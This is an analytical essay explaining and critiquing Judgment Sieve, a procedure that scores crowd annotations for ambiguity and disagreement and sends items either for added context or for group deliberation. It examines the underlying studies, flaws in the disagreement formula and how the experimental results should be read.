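# Judgment Sieve: separating ambiguity from disagreement in group judgments

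## Why group judgments are uncertain, and what Judgment Sieve proposes

Judgment Sieve is a procedure for groups that rate or classify things together, such as moderators deciding whether to take down a post, teaching assistants grading essays, and paid workers labeling data for machine learning. Such groups often split. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) proposes measuring, for each case, whether the split comes from the case being unclear or from people judging it differently. If the case is unclear, somebody gathers more information about it, and if people judge it differently, they discuss it and write down a rule.

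The system's discussion screen shows the comment "Look it up on google yourself. You are an adult. lol." Suppose five people judge whether it is toxic, meaning roughly that it is rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a conversation. Three say yes and two say no. The comment is the item, each person is an annotator, and each answer is a label.

The split could be an error. One annotator may have skimmed the comment or clicked the wrong button, and would answer differently with more care.

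It could also come from ambiguity. An annotator reads the comment carefully and still can't tell how to label it, because "lol" might soften a joke between old acquaintances or sharpen a put-down aimed at a newcomer, and the annotator can't see the message it replies to. The annotator has to answer anyway, so they pick a label.

The uncertainty could also come from disagreement. Two annotators are both sure that the comment is condescending, but one considers condescension toxic while the other reserves that word for insults and threats. Neither annotator's answer shows any uncertainty on its own; it appears only when the two answers are compared.

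Chen's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd*, distinguishes ambiguity from disagreement in the same way, by whether the uncertainty appears within each person's judgment or only when different people's judgments are compared. Ambiguity in this sense need not be a defect of the item. Chen gives the example of a diner who has no strong feelings about a mediocre restaurant but has to rate it from one to five stars.

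### What the usual fixes miss

When three people answer "toxic" and two disagree, majority vote records "toxic" and drops the other two answers, which is sensible if they were mistakes. Chen traces the habit to early crowd work, such as transcribing characters or sorting photographs, where the people commissioning the labels assumed that a right answer existed and treated workers as slightly noisy sensors. Even there, no one could reliably label some items, since a scrawl that could be a 6 or a 0 may have no answer to recover. Toxicity is harder still because no expert has the true label, and the labels that the group produces become the standard.

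Another common response is to measure how well annotators agree on each item and discard those below some cutoff, or send them to more annotators. Discarding the ambiguous comment wastes an item that one more line of conversation might have settled. Discarding the disputed comment removes material that people disagree about, so the remaining dataset looks more certain than the comments it came from. Chen and Zhang warn that such biases are easy to overlook later because few datasets come with a record of what was dropped.

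Rewriting the instructions treats every split as the result of a gap in the rules. A new line saying that condescension counts as toxic would resolve the disagreement between the two confident annotators, but it would not help the annotator who cannot tell whether the comment is condescending.

These responses all start from a count of the votes, and a three-to-two split looks the same whatever caused it. Some researchers instead train models on the full spread of answers, which preserves the split but still leaves its cause unknown. Chen and Zhang's system is for the uncertainty that remains when annotators are doing the job properly. It isn't meant to replace the standard defences against error, such as training workers or planting test questions with known answers.

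### Where the system came from

Zhang heads the Social Futures Lab at the University of Washington and came to the problem through work on online communities. A profile by the university's computer science school, the Allen School (2025), describes several tools that came from this work, including PolicyKit, which lets a community on Slack or Reddit run its own elections and juries. In "Digital Juries" (2020), Jenny Fan and Zhang had groups of six users decide moderation cases, either by blind vote or after discussion in a chat room. Participants thought the juries were procedurally fairer than ordinary platform moderation, but disagreed about whether verdicts should be binding or only advisory.

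*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, including Zhang, 2022) then compared such juries with contractors, algorithms and expert panels. People saw expert panels as the most legitimate, but the paper also concluded that any process will face opposition from people who dislike its outcomes. If so, better procedure alone will not make a contested decision look settled, and it helps to know which decisions people really contest.

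Judgment Sieve is the last system in Quan Ze Chen's dissertation, which Zhang supervised, and it builds on two earlier ones. *Goldilocks* (Chen, Weld and Zhang, 2021) is a rating tool that lets annotators mark a range on a scale instead of a single point. Cicero puts crowd workers who disagree into live text discussions. Judgment Sieve uses range ratings to decide when discussion is worth the expense.

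### Evidence that one remedy does not fit every split

Extra context changes some judgments but leaves most the same. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave two separate groups of crowd workers 250 comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the thread title and the parent comment it answered. Three people in each group judged each comment, and the researchers averaged their answers and rounded the result to toxic or not toxic. The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments (5.2%). Nine were labeled toxic only with the context, and four only without it. The paper gives "Great argument!" as an example of a comment that is hard to label alone, since it answers somebody who had just called another person "inherently stupid".

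Thirteen comments is a small sample, and the two groups had only 19 and 23 members. With three people behind each label, some of the changes probably reflect which three happened to answer. A larger study by several of the same researchers, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), gives a firmer figure. It took 10,000 posts, each already rated by ten annotators without context, and had five new annotators rate each post with its parent in view. The share of annotators calling a post toxic stayed the same for 66.1% of posts, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. When the ratings were reduced to yes or no, 94.7% of the labels did not change.

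Both studies found that context flips about one label in twenty. It mostly made the Wikipedia comments look worse and the posts in the larger collection look milder. Xenos and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the earlier one, but the two differ in direction, so it seems unsafe to assume that context generally makes comments look either milder or worse.

For Judgment Sieve, how rarely context changes a judgment matters more than the direction of the change. Most of the 10,000 posts were harmless, and annotators unanimously said so with or without the parent comment, so looking up context for every post would mostly waste effort. Showing more context can also backfire. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed more of the thread, workers tended to ignore the context altogether, and the researchers had to add a question about the parent comment to make people read it. However,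 both studies counted changed answers, which is not quite the same as measuring whether annotators became more certain.

Discussion is similarly uneven. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some judged whether product reviews were sarcastic. Others judged whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, a task that had an official definition. After everyone had answered alone, the system formed groups of three, each with one dissenter. The groups discussed the case in two rounds of text chat, and then each member privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable". A dispute counted as resolved only if everyone still active chose the same label. The researchers analysed 308 groups, 102 of which had shrunk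 to one person on each side.

On sentences with known answers, workers who had discussed a case were more accurate afterwards than workers who only took a second look or who learned how others had voted but could not talk to them. Workers also picked reasons for their disagreement from a list. Groups were less likely to settle a dispute when workers said that the case was a matter of taste, that the category had a fuzzy definition, or that the text contained contradictory evidence. In the paper's statistical model, the odds of resolving a case were about a quarter as high when everyone in the group blamed a fuzzy definition as when nobody in a similar group did, and about a ninth as high when everyone blamed a matter of taste.

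These figures need some care because workers gave their reasons after the discussion, and a group that had just failed to agree might well decide that the question was subjective. But the effect of the definition fits what workers wrote in the questionnaire. Those on the person-and-place task said that having a definition to point to had helped them, and those on the sarcasm task complained that they had none.

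Chen and Zhang cite this study for the more specific claim that deliberation can fail when context is ambiguous or missing, but the study offers little support for it. The paper lists missing context among the things that made cases confusing, but it was not a significant barrier in the model. Among resolved cases with a known answer, groups that blamed missing context were *more* likely to have reached the correct one. This may be because workers on the person-and-place task were told not to infer anything the sentence left out, so noticing a gap could be enough to settle the case. Toxicity ratings come with no such rule, so the finding may not apply to them. It is plausible that groups should clear up ambiguity before starting a discussion, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

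More recent work suggests that labels in a single set can differ for several reasons at once. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, studied a task in which annotators say how two neighbouring sentences connect (as cause, contrast, sequence in time and so on) when no word like "because" marks the link. The researchers manually sorted 300 labels, three for each of 100 sentence pairs, by the likely reason for any divergence.

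| Likely reason | Share of the 300 labels |
|---|---|
| Label matched at least one other annotator's | 35% |
| Inherent ambiguity | 31% |
| Cognitive demands (subtle cues, complex sentences) | 15% |
| Annotation error | 11% |
| Design of the task | 8% |

Error accounts for only about one in six of the labels that matched nobody else's, which is a problem for any method that treats minority answers as mistakes. But these categories only partly match Chen and Zhang's. What Yung and colleagues call inherent ambiguity includes missing context, which Judgment Sieve would also treat as ambiguity, but it also includes annotators' steady preferences for one defensible label over another, which Judgment Sieve would count as disagreement. The sorting also depended on how the researchers interpreted other people's labels. They noticed that some annotators chose "no relation" whenever a pair was difficult,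 so a label that looked like a firm opinion actually meant "I don't know". Such doubt is hard to detect afterwards, which is a good reason to let annotators express it while they are still looking at the item.

### The five steps

Judgment Sieve handles each item as follows.

1. **Collect.** Annotators judge the item separately. On a rating scale, each marks the lowest and highest positions that seem acceptable, not a single point.
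2. **Score.** From those ranges the system calculates two numbers for the item, one for ambiguity and one for disagreement.
3. **Assign a remedy.** If the ambiguity score passes a set threshold, somebody gathers context for the item. If the disagreement score passes its threshold, a new group judges the item, discusses its differences live and proposes a guideline.
4. **Add what the remedy produced.** Context goes with the item it belongs to. Guidelines go into the instructions for the whole task.
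5. **Repeat** until the remaining uncertainty is acceptable.

If most annotators were unsure about the "look it up" comment, the next round of annotators would see it along with the message it answered. If they were sure but disagreed widely, a small group would argue about it and might propose, say, that condescension counts as toxic.

A parent comment affects only one item, while a guideline affects every item that later annotators judge, including many that nobody had disagreed about. Chen and Zhang also ask deliberating groups for a general rule, whereas a jury reaches a verdict on one case and the groups that Schaekermann and colleagues studied were trying to settle a label. A general rule directly addresses the fuzzy definitions that seem to have kept those groups from agreeing.

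### Why not "reducible" and "irreducible"?

Statisticians already distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the thing being studied, such as a dice roll, and further study will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of our instruments or knowledge, and improving them reduces it. In Chen's example, people in a group vary in height however carefully you measure them, but an imprecise tape measure adds uncertainty that a better one would remove.

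The Goldilocks paper, by Chen and colleagues, adopted this division, equating aleatoric uncertainty with "irreducible ambiguity inherent to the item" and epistemic uncertainty with disagreement. Judgment Sieve, published two years later, deals with ambiguity entirely by reducing it, which conflicts with the earlier definition if "irreducible" is taken literally.

They are compatible if "irreducible" means irreducible given what the annotator can see. Goldilocks treats the item as fixed, and an annotator who sees only "Great argument!" can't tell what it was a reply to. Judgment Sieve changes the item by adding the parent comment.

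Chen and Zhang give a related reason for not adopting the statisticians' terms as they stand: uncertainty that looks irreducible may later turn out to have an unidentified cause. In the dissertation's example, annotators differ over whether profanity makes a comment toxic, and this looks like personal taste, which no measurement will remove. Then someone finds that the difference follows cultural background. Researchers could collect that information and model the difference, so the uncertainty has moved from aleatoric to epistemic even though the comments and annotators haven't changed. Chen and Zhang also have a practical reason, which is that ambiguity and disagreement correspond directly to what their rating tool records. They say that other tasks may call for other categories.

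These definitions of ambiguity and disagreement don't imply that either will go away. The lukewarm diner may still hesitate between two stars and three after reading every review of the restaurant. People who disagree about profanity may still disagree after an hour's discussion, and may have good reason to. Experiments are needed to find out whether context lowers ambiguity and whether deliberation lowers disagreement.

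## How to measure ambiguity and disagreement separately

A single rating doesn't show how sure the annotator was, so Chen and Zhang used Goldilocks, the range-rating tool. Annotators compare items with each other, and the tool infers their uncertainty from where the comparisons stop being clear. Chen and Zhang decided against asking annotators how confident they were because people are generally bad at estimating their own uncertainty.

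### Marking a range

Goldilocks shows a scale with about five to seven example items, called anchors, already on it and spread as far apart as possible. On a toxicity scale, a polite question might sit near the left end, a sarcastic remark in the middle and a threat near the right end.

To set the lower bound for a new comment, the annotator moves a handle from the far left past every anchor that is clearly less toxic than the comment, and stops when they can no longer say so with confidence. They then set the upper bound by moving a second handle from the far right past every anchor that is clearly more toxic, and stop in the same way. The annotator finds any position between the handles acceptable. If the handles meet, the annotator is completely certain.

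As a handle moves, the tool also shows the nearest items on either side to allow finer adjustments. Each finished item joins that annotator's scale as a possible anchor for the next one. Anchors can have ranges too, so while the annotator looks for a lower bound, the tool displays each anchor at its upper bound. A new comment therefore counts as more toxic than an anchor only if it falls above the anchor's whole range.

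The person setting up the scale has to place the first anchors with nothing to compare them to. The tool draws items at random, and that person swaps them until the set is varied, then gives each one a single position. Chen and colleagues found in pilot studies that collecting ranges at this stage wasn't feasible. An anchor that is itself hard to place can't help anyone narrow down a new item, so ambiguous anchors limit how narrow any range can be. For Judgment Sieve, Chen and Zhang chose five evenly spaced anchors per task from the items that earlier annotators had rated most consistently.

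Anchors also remove some disagreement before anyone measures it. In the first Goldilocks experiment, ten annotators placed each item at a single point using text labels such as "Somewhat Toxic", and ten others used seven example items instead. With examples, ratings varied about 13% less for both toxicity and satiety (how filling a food in a photo would be). But when people guessed someone's age from a portrait, ratings varied 61% more with examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that everyone already understands a scale marked in years, so examples had little to add. The full version of the tool shows both text labels and examples.

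### Whether ranges capture something that single ratings miss

The third Goldilocks experiment tested the ranges themselves. It used 100 Wikipedia comments and 80 food photos in groups of ten, and five annotators marked ranges for each group. Other workers compared every pair of items within a group and said which comment was more toxic, or which food was more filling, or that they couldn't tell the two apart. The share of workers giving each answer was the standard for judging the ranges.

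Chen and colleagues then tried to reconstruct those shares from three kinds of data:

- **Ranges.** If an annotator's ranges for two items overlap, that annotator counts as unable to tell them apart.
- **Single ratings at face value.** An annotator who rates one comment 0.52 and another 0.50 counts as finding the first more toxic. This assumes that there is no ambiguity.
- **Pooled single ratings.** All the ratings of an item become one 95% confidence interval, and two items with overlapping intervals count as indistinguishable for everybody. This assumes that all the variation between annotators is ambiguity.

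Judgment Sieve measured the error as a Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much you would have to shift one set of shares to turn it into the other. A lower distance means a smaller error.

| Data | Toxicity | Satiety |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | 0.332 | 0.424 |
| Single ratings at face value | 0.367 | 0.449 |
| Pooled single ratings | 0.451 | 0.597 |

Ranges came closest in both tasks, but their lead over single ratings taken at face value was only 9% for toxicity and 6% for satiety, and the paper reports no significance test for it. The people marking ranges also saw example items, while those giving single ratings saw only text labels. Examples alone had made ratings of both kinds more consistent, so they may explain some of the lead.

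The case against pooling is stronger. Of the pairs of comments that workers could tell apart in direct comparisons, 43.5% were indistinguishable under pooling and 22.1% under ranges. For the food photos, the figures were 68.1% and 30.9%. Treating all variation between people as ambiguity therefore exaggerates the ambiguity considerably, and Chen and Zhang note that most common rating tools provide no other data for estimating it.

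Chen and colleagues also checked whether items with wide ranges were the ones whose single ratings varied most. They found almost no relationship in either task, with R² (the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for) below 0.01 in both. For example, single ratings of foods that looked less filling varied a lot, but the ranges were no wider than for other foods, probably because each person was sure of an answer that others didn't share.

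You would also expect a correlation near zero if the widths were mostly noise, and an average over five people is noisy. So this result alone can't establish that range width measures ambiguity. The comparison with directly collected pairs is better evidence, despite its flaws.

Ranges take longer to collect than single ratings. The median worker took 593 seconds, including training, to give ranges for ten comments, compared with 238 seconds for single ratings. For food photos, the medians were 430 and 308 seconds. Collecting single ratings and then comparing all 45 pairs in a group would take even longer, about 740 seconds for comments and 821 for photos.

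### The two scores

Suppose that n annotators have each marked a range for the same item on a scale from 0 to 1. Annotator i's range runs from l_i to u_i. The ambiguity score is the average width of the ranges:

M_a = (1/n) × Σ_i (u_i − l_i)

The disagreement score starts from how much the ranges overlap. For each pair of annotators, Chen and Zhang take the length of the stretch that both ranges cover and divide it by the width of the first annotator's range:

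Overlap(i, j) = (length shared by i and j) / (u_i − l_i)

The overlap between two annotators depends on whose range it is measured against. If one annotator marks [0.4, 0.5] and another marks [0.2, 0.8], the first annotator's overlap is 1 because the second accepts everything the first accepts. The second annotator's overlap is 0.17 because the first accepts only a sixth of what the second accepts. The score includes both overlaps.

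Overlap alone would be a poor measure of agreement because ambiguous items get wide ranges, and wide ranges overlap whether or not people agree. Two ranges that each cover 60% of the scale, for example, must share at least 20% of it. Chen and Zhang therefore subtract the overlap that they would expect by chance. They reason that if annotator j's range were placed at random on the scale, it would on average cover a share of i's range equal to its own width, so a range covering 30% of the scale would cover about 30% of i's range.

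Agreement_i = Σ_(j≠i) [Overlap(i, j) − (u_j − l_j)]

M_d = −(1/n) × Σ_i Agreement_i

Because of the minus sign, a higher M_d means more disagreement. M_d is positive when the ranges overlap less than expected by chance and negative when they overlap more.

If three annotators mark an item [0.2, 0.8], [0.3, 0.8] and [0.2, 0.7], the widths are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, so M_a is 0.53. The first annotator's range overlaps each of the others by 0.5, which is 0.83 of its own width. Subtracting the chance overlap of 0.5 leaves 0.33 for each, or 0.67 in total. The same calculation gives 0.70 for each of the other annotators. The average is 0.69, so M_d is −0.69. The annotators are all unsure where the item belongs, but about the same part of the scale.

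For another item, the annotators are each sure of their judgment but disagree with one another, giving ranges of [0.1, 0.2], [0.5, 0.6] and [0.8, 0.9]. Each range is 0.1 wide, so M_a is 0.10. None of the ranges overlap, so each annotator gets 0 − 0.1 for each of two peers, and M_d is +0.20.

### Weaknesses of the disagreement score

The scores separate those two items well, but others come out oddly. The problems below follow from the arithmetic, not from any experiment.

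M_d still depends on the width of the ranges after chance overlap is subtracted. When no ranges overlap, every overlap term is zero and only the widths remain, so M_d equals (n − 1) × M_a, a constant multiple of the ambiguity score. Two annotators at opposite ends of the scale who mark [0.05, 0.10] and [0.90, 0.95] get an M_d of only 0.05. Two who mark [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1] get 0.4, although they are much less sure and their ranges are closer together. Two annotators can get at most 0.5, when their ranges fill the scale and meet without overlapping.

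The distance between ranges that don't overlap doesn't affect M_d. If the second confident annotator's range moved from [0.90, 0.95] to [0.11, 0.16], right next to the first annotator's range, M_d would still be 0.05.

A group that splits into two camps can even score as agreeing. Suppose that three annotators mark [0.05, 0.10] and two mark [0.90, 0.95]. Narrow ranges rarely coincide by chance, so each match within a camp counts as strong agreement and outweighs the small penalty for missing the other camp. M_d is −1.40, close to the −1.60 for five annotators who agree completely by all marking [0.2, 0.8]. If the ranges within each camp were side by side without overlapping, M_d would be +0.20. Small differences within a camp can therefore affect M_d more than the wide gap between camps.

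M_d also grows with the number of annotators, because the formula adds up each annotator's agreement with all their peers and doesn't divide by the number of peers. Five annotators with separate ranges 0.1 wide get 0.40, twice the score of three. Chen repeats the formula in this form in the dissertation. The scores are comparable only if every item has the same number of annotators. Dividing by the number of peers, n − 1, would fix this.

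If an annotator brings the two handles together, the range has zero width and the overlap formula divides by zero. Goldilocks treats a zero-width range as complete certainty, so the score is undefined for the most certain annotators. Software that uses the formula needs an extra rule, such as counting a single point as fully overlapping any range that contains it.

The estimate of chance overlap is also wrong for most positions on the scale. A range can't extend past the ends of the scale, so a randomly placed one covers the middle more often than its width suggests and the ends less often. For example, a range that fills half the scale always includes the midpoint. The formula therefore overstates agreement on items near the middle. For the first worked item, correcting for this moves M_d from −0.69 to −0.21, assuming every position where the range fits is equally likely. The item still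 counts as agreed, but most of the apparent agreement disappears.

Judgment Sieve uses the scores mainly to pick out the items that most need a remedy. The errors matter for this use because they don't affect every item equally. They favor items with fairly wide, separate ranges over items on which confident people take opposite sides, even though the latter seem to need discussion at least as much.

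### Yes-or-no labels

Many labeling tasks, such as deciding whether to remove a post or leave it up, have no scale on which to mark a range. For these tasks, Chen and Zhang suggest soft labels, in which each annotator spreads probability over the possible answers, such as 70% toxic and 30% not toxic. The spread within one annotator's probabilities would measure ambiguity, and the divergence between annotators' probabilities would measure disagreement. Chen and Zhang didn't test this. Soft labels also require people to put a number on their own uncertainty, which Goldilocks was meant to avoid.

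Chen's dissertation describes another method, in which annotators judge a new case by choosing past cases as precedents. They mark a precedent as positive if its reasoning carries over to the new case, and as negative if it doesn't. Chen treats it as a sign of ambiguity when one annotator picks a precedent that another leaves out, and as a sign of disagreement when one marks a precedent positive and another marks it negative, even if both reach the same verdict. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) sets out similar steps for people and for language models.

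Chen tested part of this on 25 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. On average, 52.8% of annotators chose the most popular positive precedent. After Chen removed the ten past cases most similar to each post, only 43.0% did. So annotators' choices become less consistent when good precedents are missing. The experiment didn't check whether conflicting choices indicate genuine disagreement.

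Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) give the neatest separation for yes-or-no judgments in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They wanted to know how clearly a written rule settles particular cases, and they credit Chen and Zhang with a similar distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty. Each rater says whether the rule permits a case, and then whether it prohibits it. A rater who answers yes and then no gets 1, one who answers no and then yes gets 0, and one who gives the same answer twice gets 0.5. For example, a rule against using AI for homework doesn't clearly permit or prohibit a student using AI to quiz herself, so a rater might answer no twice.

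Dong and colleagues treat each value x as the probability that the rater would rule in favor. If x̄ is the average over all raters, the score for the case is

d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

This is the probability that two independently drawn verdicts conflict, doubled so that it runs from 0 to 1. It splits exactly into two parts:

d = 4 × (average of x(1 − x) over the raters) + 4 × (variance of x between raters)

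The total has two parts, uncertainty within individual raters and differences between them. Dong and colleagues call the total "ambiguity", but Chen and Zhang use that term only for the first part and call the second "disagreement". Four raters are enough to show how the two parts differ.

| Raters' values | Total score | Within raters | Between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
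| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The same arithmetic works for labeling comments, if annotators say both whether a comment is toxic and whether it is acceptable. Suppose five annotators split three to two in calling the "look it up" comment toxic. If they are all sure, the values are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the score is 0.96, all of it between annotators. If the three who voted "toxic" could equally have voted "acceptable", the values are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the score is 0.84, with 0.60 within annotators and 0.24 between them.

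Unlike M_d, this measure gives its highest disagreement score to a group evenly divided between two confident camps, and adding more annotators in the same proportions doesn't change that score. But it is coarse, since each person's value can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A careless annotator who contradicts themselves also gets 0.5, and the formula can't distinguish carelessness from real doubt. Dong and colleagues also warn that their scores for rules are comparable only when they come from the same cases and the same pool of raters.

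The same split could also fix some problems with ranges. If every position within an annotator's range is equally acceptable, the variance within that range is its width squared, divided by 12. The variance between annotators is then the variance of the midpoints of their ranges. The confident pair at [0.05, 0.10] and [0.90, 0.95] would get 0.18 for disagreement, and the less certain pair at [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1] would get 0.09. M_d ranks the two pairs in the opposite order. Ranges of zero width would not cause problems either. However, Chen and Zhang's experiments used M_d, so their results on disagreement are subject to its weaknesses.

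## Choosing context or deliberation, and what the experiments found

Chen and Zhang tried both remedies on two rating tasks. In one, workers rated the similarity of word pairs such as "tiger" and "feline". In the other, they rated the toxicity of comments from the Wikipedia talk pages that Pavlopoulos and colleagues had used. Each task had 50 randomly chosen items, split into five groups of ten. To keep the reading short, the toxicity task excluded any comment that was longer than 280 characters or replied to one that was.

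For each task, 25 Mechanical Turk workers rated the items without help as a baseline, another 25 rated them with context, and another 25 rated them with new guidelines. Each worker marked ranges for ten items, so every item got five ranges in each condition. Nobody took part in more than one condition of the same task.

### The remedies as tested

Chen and Zhang chose items that already had context, so nobody had to look for it, and showed it to the context workers but not the baseline workers. For a comment, the context was its parent comment. For a word pair, it was an example sentence for each word, taken from the lexical database WordNet or an online dictionary. If a word had several meanings, they picked one at random.

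The experiment therefore tests the effect of context once somebody has it. Chen and Zhang suggest that in real use, moderators could list the ambiguous cases, say what information would settle each one, and send investigators to search logs and account records. People who commission labels could instead ask workers to invent a context that clarifies the item, although this seems to replace the item as much as clarify it.

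For deliberation, Chen and Zhang recruited 40 other workers, four for each group of ten items. A human facilitator matched each worker with one or two partners. The partners first marked their ranges separately, then saw everyone's ranges on a single scale next to a live chat. They could leave only after someone had proposed a guideline. Chen and Zhang removed near-duplicate guidelines, lightly reworded the rest, and added six to the word similarity instructions and five to the toxicity instructions. One toxicity guideline was "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic."

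The workers who rated items with the new guidelines had not taken part in the deliberation that produced them, so the results show the effect of the guidelines, not whether discussion changes people's minds. Participants in the deliberation read on screen that there was no single correct guideline. In the practice example, about comparing the size of round objects, acceptable rules included counting only the circle and counting the space the whole object takes up. Such rules can make annotators more consistent without making them more accurate.

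### Which items get which remedy

The selection rule uses only the baseline scores. Chen and Zhang ranked the 50 items in each task by ambiguity and again by disagreement, and set the cutoff at the top 10%, which is five items on each list. Then, for each item:

1. If it is among the five most ambiguous, it gets context, whatever its disagreement score.
2. Otherwise, if it is among the five with the most disagreement, it gets the guidelines.
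3. Otherwise, it keeps its baseline ratings.

Chen and Zhang check ambiguity first because they expect discussion to fail when the item is unclear. They cite Schaekermann and colleagues, whose study gives this idea little support. A simpler reason is that people who argue about a comment none of them understands may write a rule about something the comment doesn't do, and that rule then applies to every other item. Chen and Zhang accept that the order should sometimes be reversed. When moderators face a new kind of misinformation, as they did early in the COVID-19 pandemic, talking first may help them work out what evidence to collect.

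Because the cutoff is based on rank, the rule would send five of the 50 items for context even if everyone were sure about all of them and agreed. A group therefore also needs an absolute standard for when to stop, which the procedure leaves to the group.

Chen and Zhang simulated cutoffs from 5% to 25%, but they recommend repeating the rounds rather than searching for the best cutoff. Finding it would require applying every remedy to every item, which the procedure is meant to avoid. With repeated rounds, once context has made a comment clear, the next round can show whether people disagree about it, and deliberation is then more likely to work. They compare the cutoff to a learning rate, which controls how much a machine learning model changes at each training step. A low cutoff changes less in each round, but it also makes the remedies less likely to cancel each other out.

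Chen adds that a group making short-term decisions may want the same people in every round, since the remedies respond to those people's uncertainty. Over longer periods, new people would show whether norms had shifted. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the experiments covered only one round.

### Changes in the scores

| Items | Remedy | Score | Word similarity | Toxicity | Significant at 0.01? |
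|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 most ambiguous | Context | Ambiguity | −21.4% | −25.7% | Yes |
| 5 most disputed | Guidelines | Disagreement | −22.2% | −11.2% | Yes |
| All 50 | Context | Disagreement | +2.06% | +3.54% | No |

In both tasks, each remedy lowered the score it was meant to lower (p < 0.001 in all four cases). But each result comes from five items, with 25 ranges per condition.

It is less clear whether it matters which remedy an item gets. Chen and Zhang used Tukey's test, which compares every pair of conditions, and reported significant reductions in the score only between the baseline and the matching remedy. The mismatched remedy didn't differ significantly from the baseline or from the matching remedy. Five items may be too few to show a difference.

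As a side effect, guidelines significantly raised ambiguity on the five most disputed word pairs. Some guidelines from the discussions said that opposites count as similar, and that a cause and its effect are more similar than they would otherwise be. Chen and Zhang suspect that such rules gave annotators more kinds of similarity to consider, so people who had been sure of different answers became unsure. If so, the guidelines turned some of the disagreement into ambiguity, and a second round would add context to those pairs.

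This side effect also makes the 22.2% fall in disagreement harder to interpret, because wider ranges alone can lower the disagreement score. If five annotators placed their ranges at random, with every position where a range fits equally likely, the score would average about −0.27 for ranges covering 30% of the scale and about −0.67 for ranges covering half. The score drops even though the annotators agree no more than before, because the formula underestimates how much wide ranges overlap by chance. When annotators place their ranges at opposite ends of the scale, widening them can raise the score instead, so the size of the effect on these five pairs is unknown.

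The percentages for disagreement have another problem, because disagreement scores can be negative. A fall of 0.11 from −0.50 is 22% if you ignore the minus sign, while the same fall from +0.20 is 55%. Chen and Zhang don't say how they calculated these percentages. So 22.2% and 11.2% don't reliably show that guidelines worked twice as well for word pairs as for comments, and neither figure is safe to compare with the falls in ambiguity.

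Giving context to all 50 items significantly lowered average ambiguity in both tasks (p = 0.0027 for word pairs and below 0.001 for comments), while average disagreement rose slightly. Chen and Zhang suggest that the parent comments clarified the situation and so exposed different ideas of what toxicity is. That is plausible, but the increase may also be chance. Neither task's increase met the 0.01 significance level they had set in advance (p = 0.026 for comments). These increases are the main support for their warning that giving every item the same remedy reduces one kind of uncertainty but raises the other.

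Providing the guidelines for all 50 items did not significantly change either score, though both averages rose slightly. Chen and Zhang read the guidelines and found many of them narrow or vague. One guideline, for example, was that words in a natural progression are more similar, but annotators could still disagree about what counts as one.

The lack of an overall benefit is more discouraging because the guidelines seem to have had an easy test. Four workers discussed each group of ten items, with ten discussions each, which suggests that they covered all 50 items in each task. New annotators then used the resulting guidelines to rate the same items. A rule should work best on the cases its writers had in mind, so the falls of 22.2% and 11.2% would probably be smaller for new items.

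### When context should increase uncertainty

Adding context made some word pairs more ambiguous, including "bank, money". The example sentence for "bank" was "He sat on the bank of the river". Without it, annotators had probably thought only of a financial bank, which is closely related to money. The sentence reminded them that "bank" can also mean the side of a river, which has little to do with money.

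Chen and Zhang consider this result desirable, even though the score got worse. The baseline annotators were sure only because none of them had thought of riverbanks, and if the pair could refer to either meaning, the wider ranges are more accurate. But you could argue that "money" already made clear which bank was meant, and that a randomly chosen sentence then made it less clear. Chen notes that the instructions didn't say whether the sentence fixes the word's meaning or only illustrates one possible meaning. Annotators might disagree about that in the next round, and a guideline could settle it.

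A lower ambiguity score isn't always an improvement. People can be confident because they all make the same unexamined assumption, and a misleading parent comment could make everyone confidently wrong. The experiments measured how certain and consistent the ratings were, but not whether they were better.

### How much the scores would have fallen anyway

Chen and Zhang chose the most uncertain items by their baseline scores, and items chosen this way tend to score lower when measured again. Some really are ambiguous, but others reached the top five because their raters happened to mark wide ranges, and new raters will probably mark narrower ones. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that it is easily mistaken for the effect of a program when there is no equivalent comparison group.

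The size of the effect depends on how well a first measurement predicts a second. Bouka, Pagkalidou and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, describe a common correction that moves an extreme score toward the average according to the correlation r between the two measurements:

expected second score = average + r × (first score − average)

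Suppose that the average ambiguity score is 0.3, the selected items average 0.5, and r is 0.7. The expected second score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, a fall of 12% even with no remedy. If r were about 0.47, the expected fall would be 21.4%, which is what Chen and Zhang found for word pairs. These inputs are illustrative because the paper doesn't report this correlation, but an average over five people is noisy enough to make a low correlation plausible.

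How workers were assigned could make the problem worse. From the numbers, the same five people appear to have rated all ten items in a group. If those five tended to mark wide ranges for everything, their items would rank near the top for ambiguity, and replacing the workers would lower all those scores together.

The experiments partly check for regression to the mean, which should lower ambiguity or disagreement when new workers rate the items that scored highest on it. Ambiguity did not fall significantly when new workers rated the most ambiguous items with guidelines but no context, and disagreement did not fall significantly when new workers rated the most disputed items with context. This counts against the idea that new raters alone produce a large drop.

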